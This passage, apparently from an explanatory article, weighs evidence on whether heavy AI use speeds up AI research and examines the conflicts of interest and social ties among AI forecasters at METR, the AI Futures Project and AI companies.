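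OpenAI's latest figures also give some support to the sceptics. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one for Anthropic, even though many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If both companies' figures are right, heavy use of AI doesn't reliably double the pace of research.

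### Who has a stake

People on each side have ties to the companies they write about. Jonas Vollmer, who worked on *AI 2027*, belongs to an investment firm that bought an early stake in Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who has warned, in a personal capacity, of a possible catastrophe within six months. METR acknowledged in May 2026 that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Several people who doubted METR's result work for Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mother Jones also has a conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

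None of this shows that anyone's forecast is dishonest, and the forecasters don't all have the same financial interests. Vollmer's firm would profit from Anthropic's success, but the AI Futures Project wants the whole industry to pause.

Another problem is that the most alarmed forecasters have social ties, so they are not independent of one another. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR and the AI Futures Project work in the same Berkeley building, one floor apart. Greenblatt helped with Cotra's calculations, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft. Kokotajlo has said that he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI's help to engineers is growing. The formula for copies that share errors also applies to people. If the errors of these four forecasters had a correlation of 0.5, their average forecast would carry about as much information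 as 1.6 independent forecasts.
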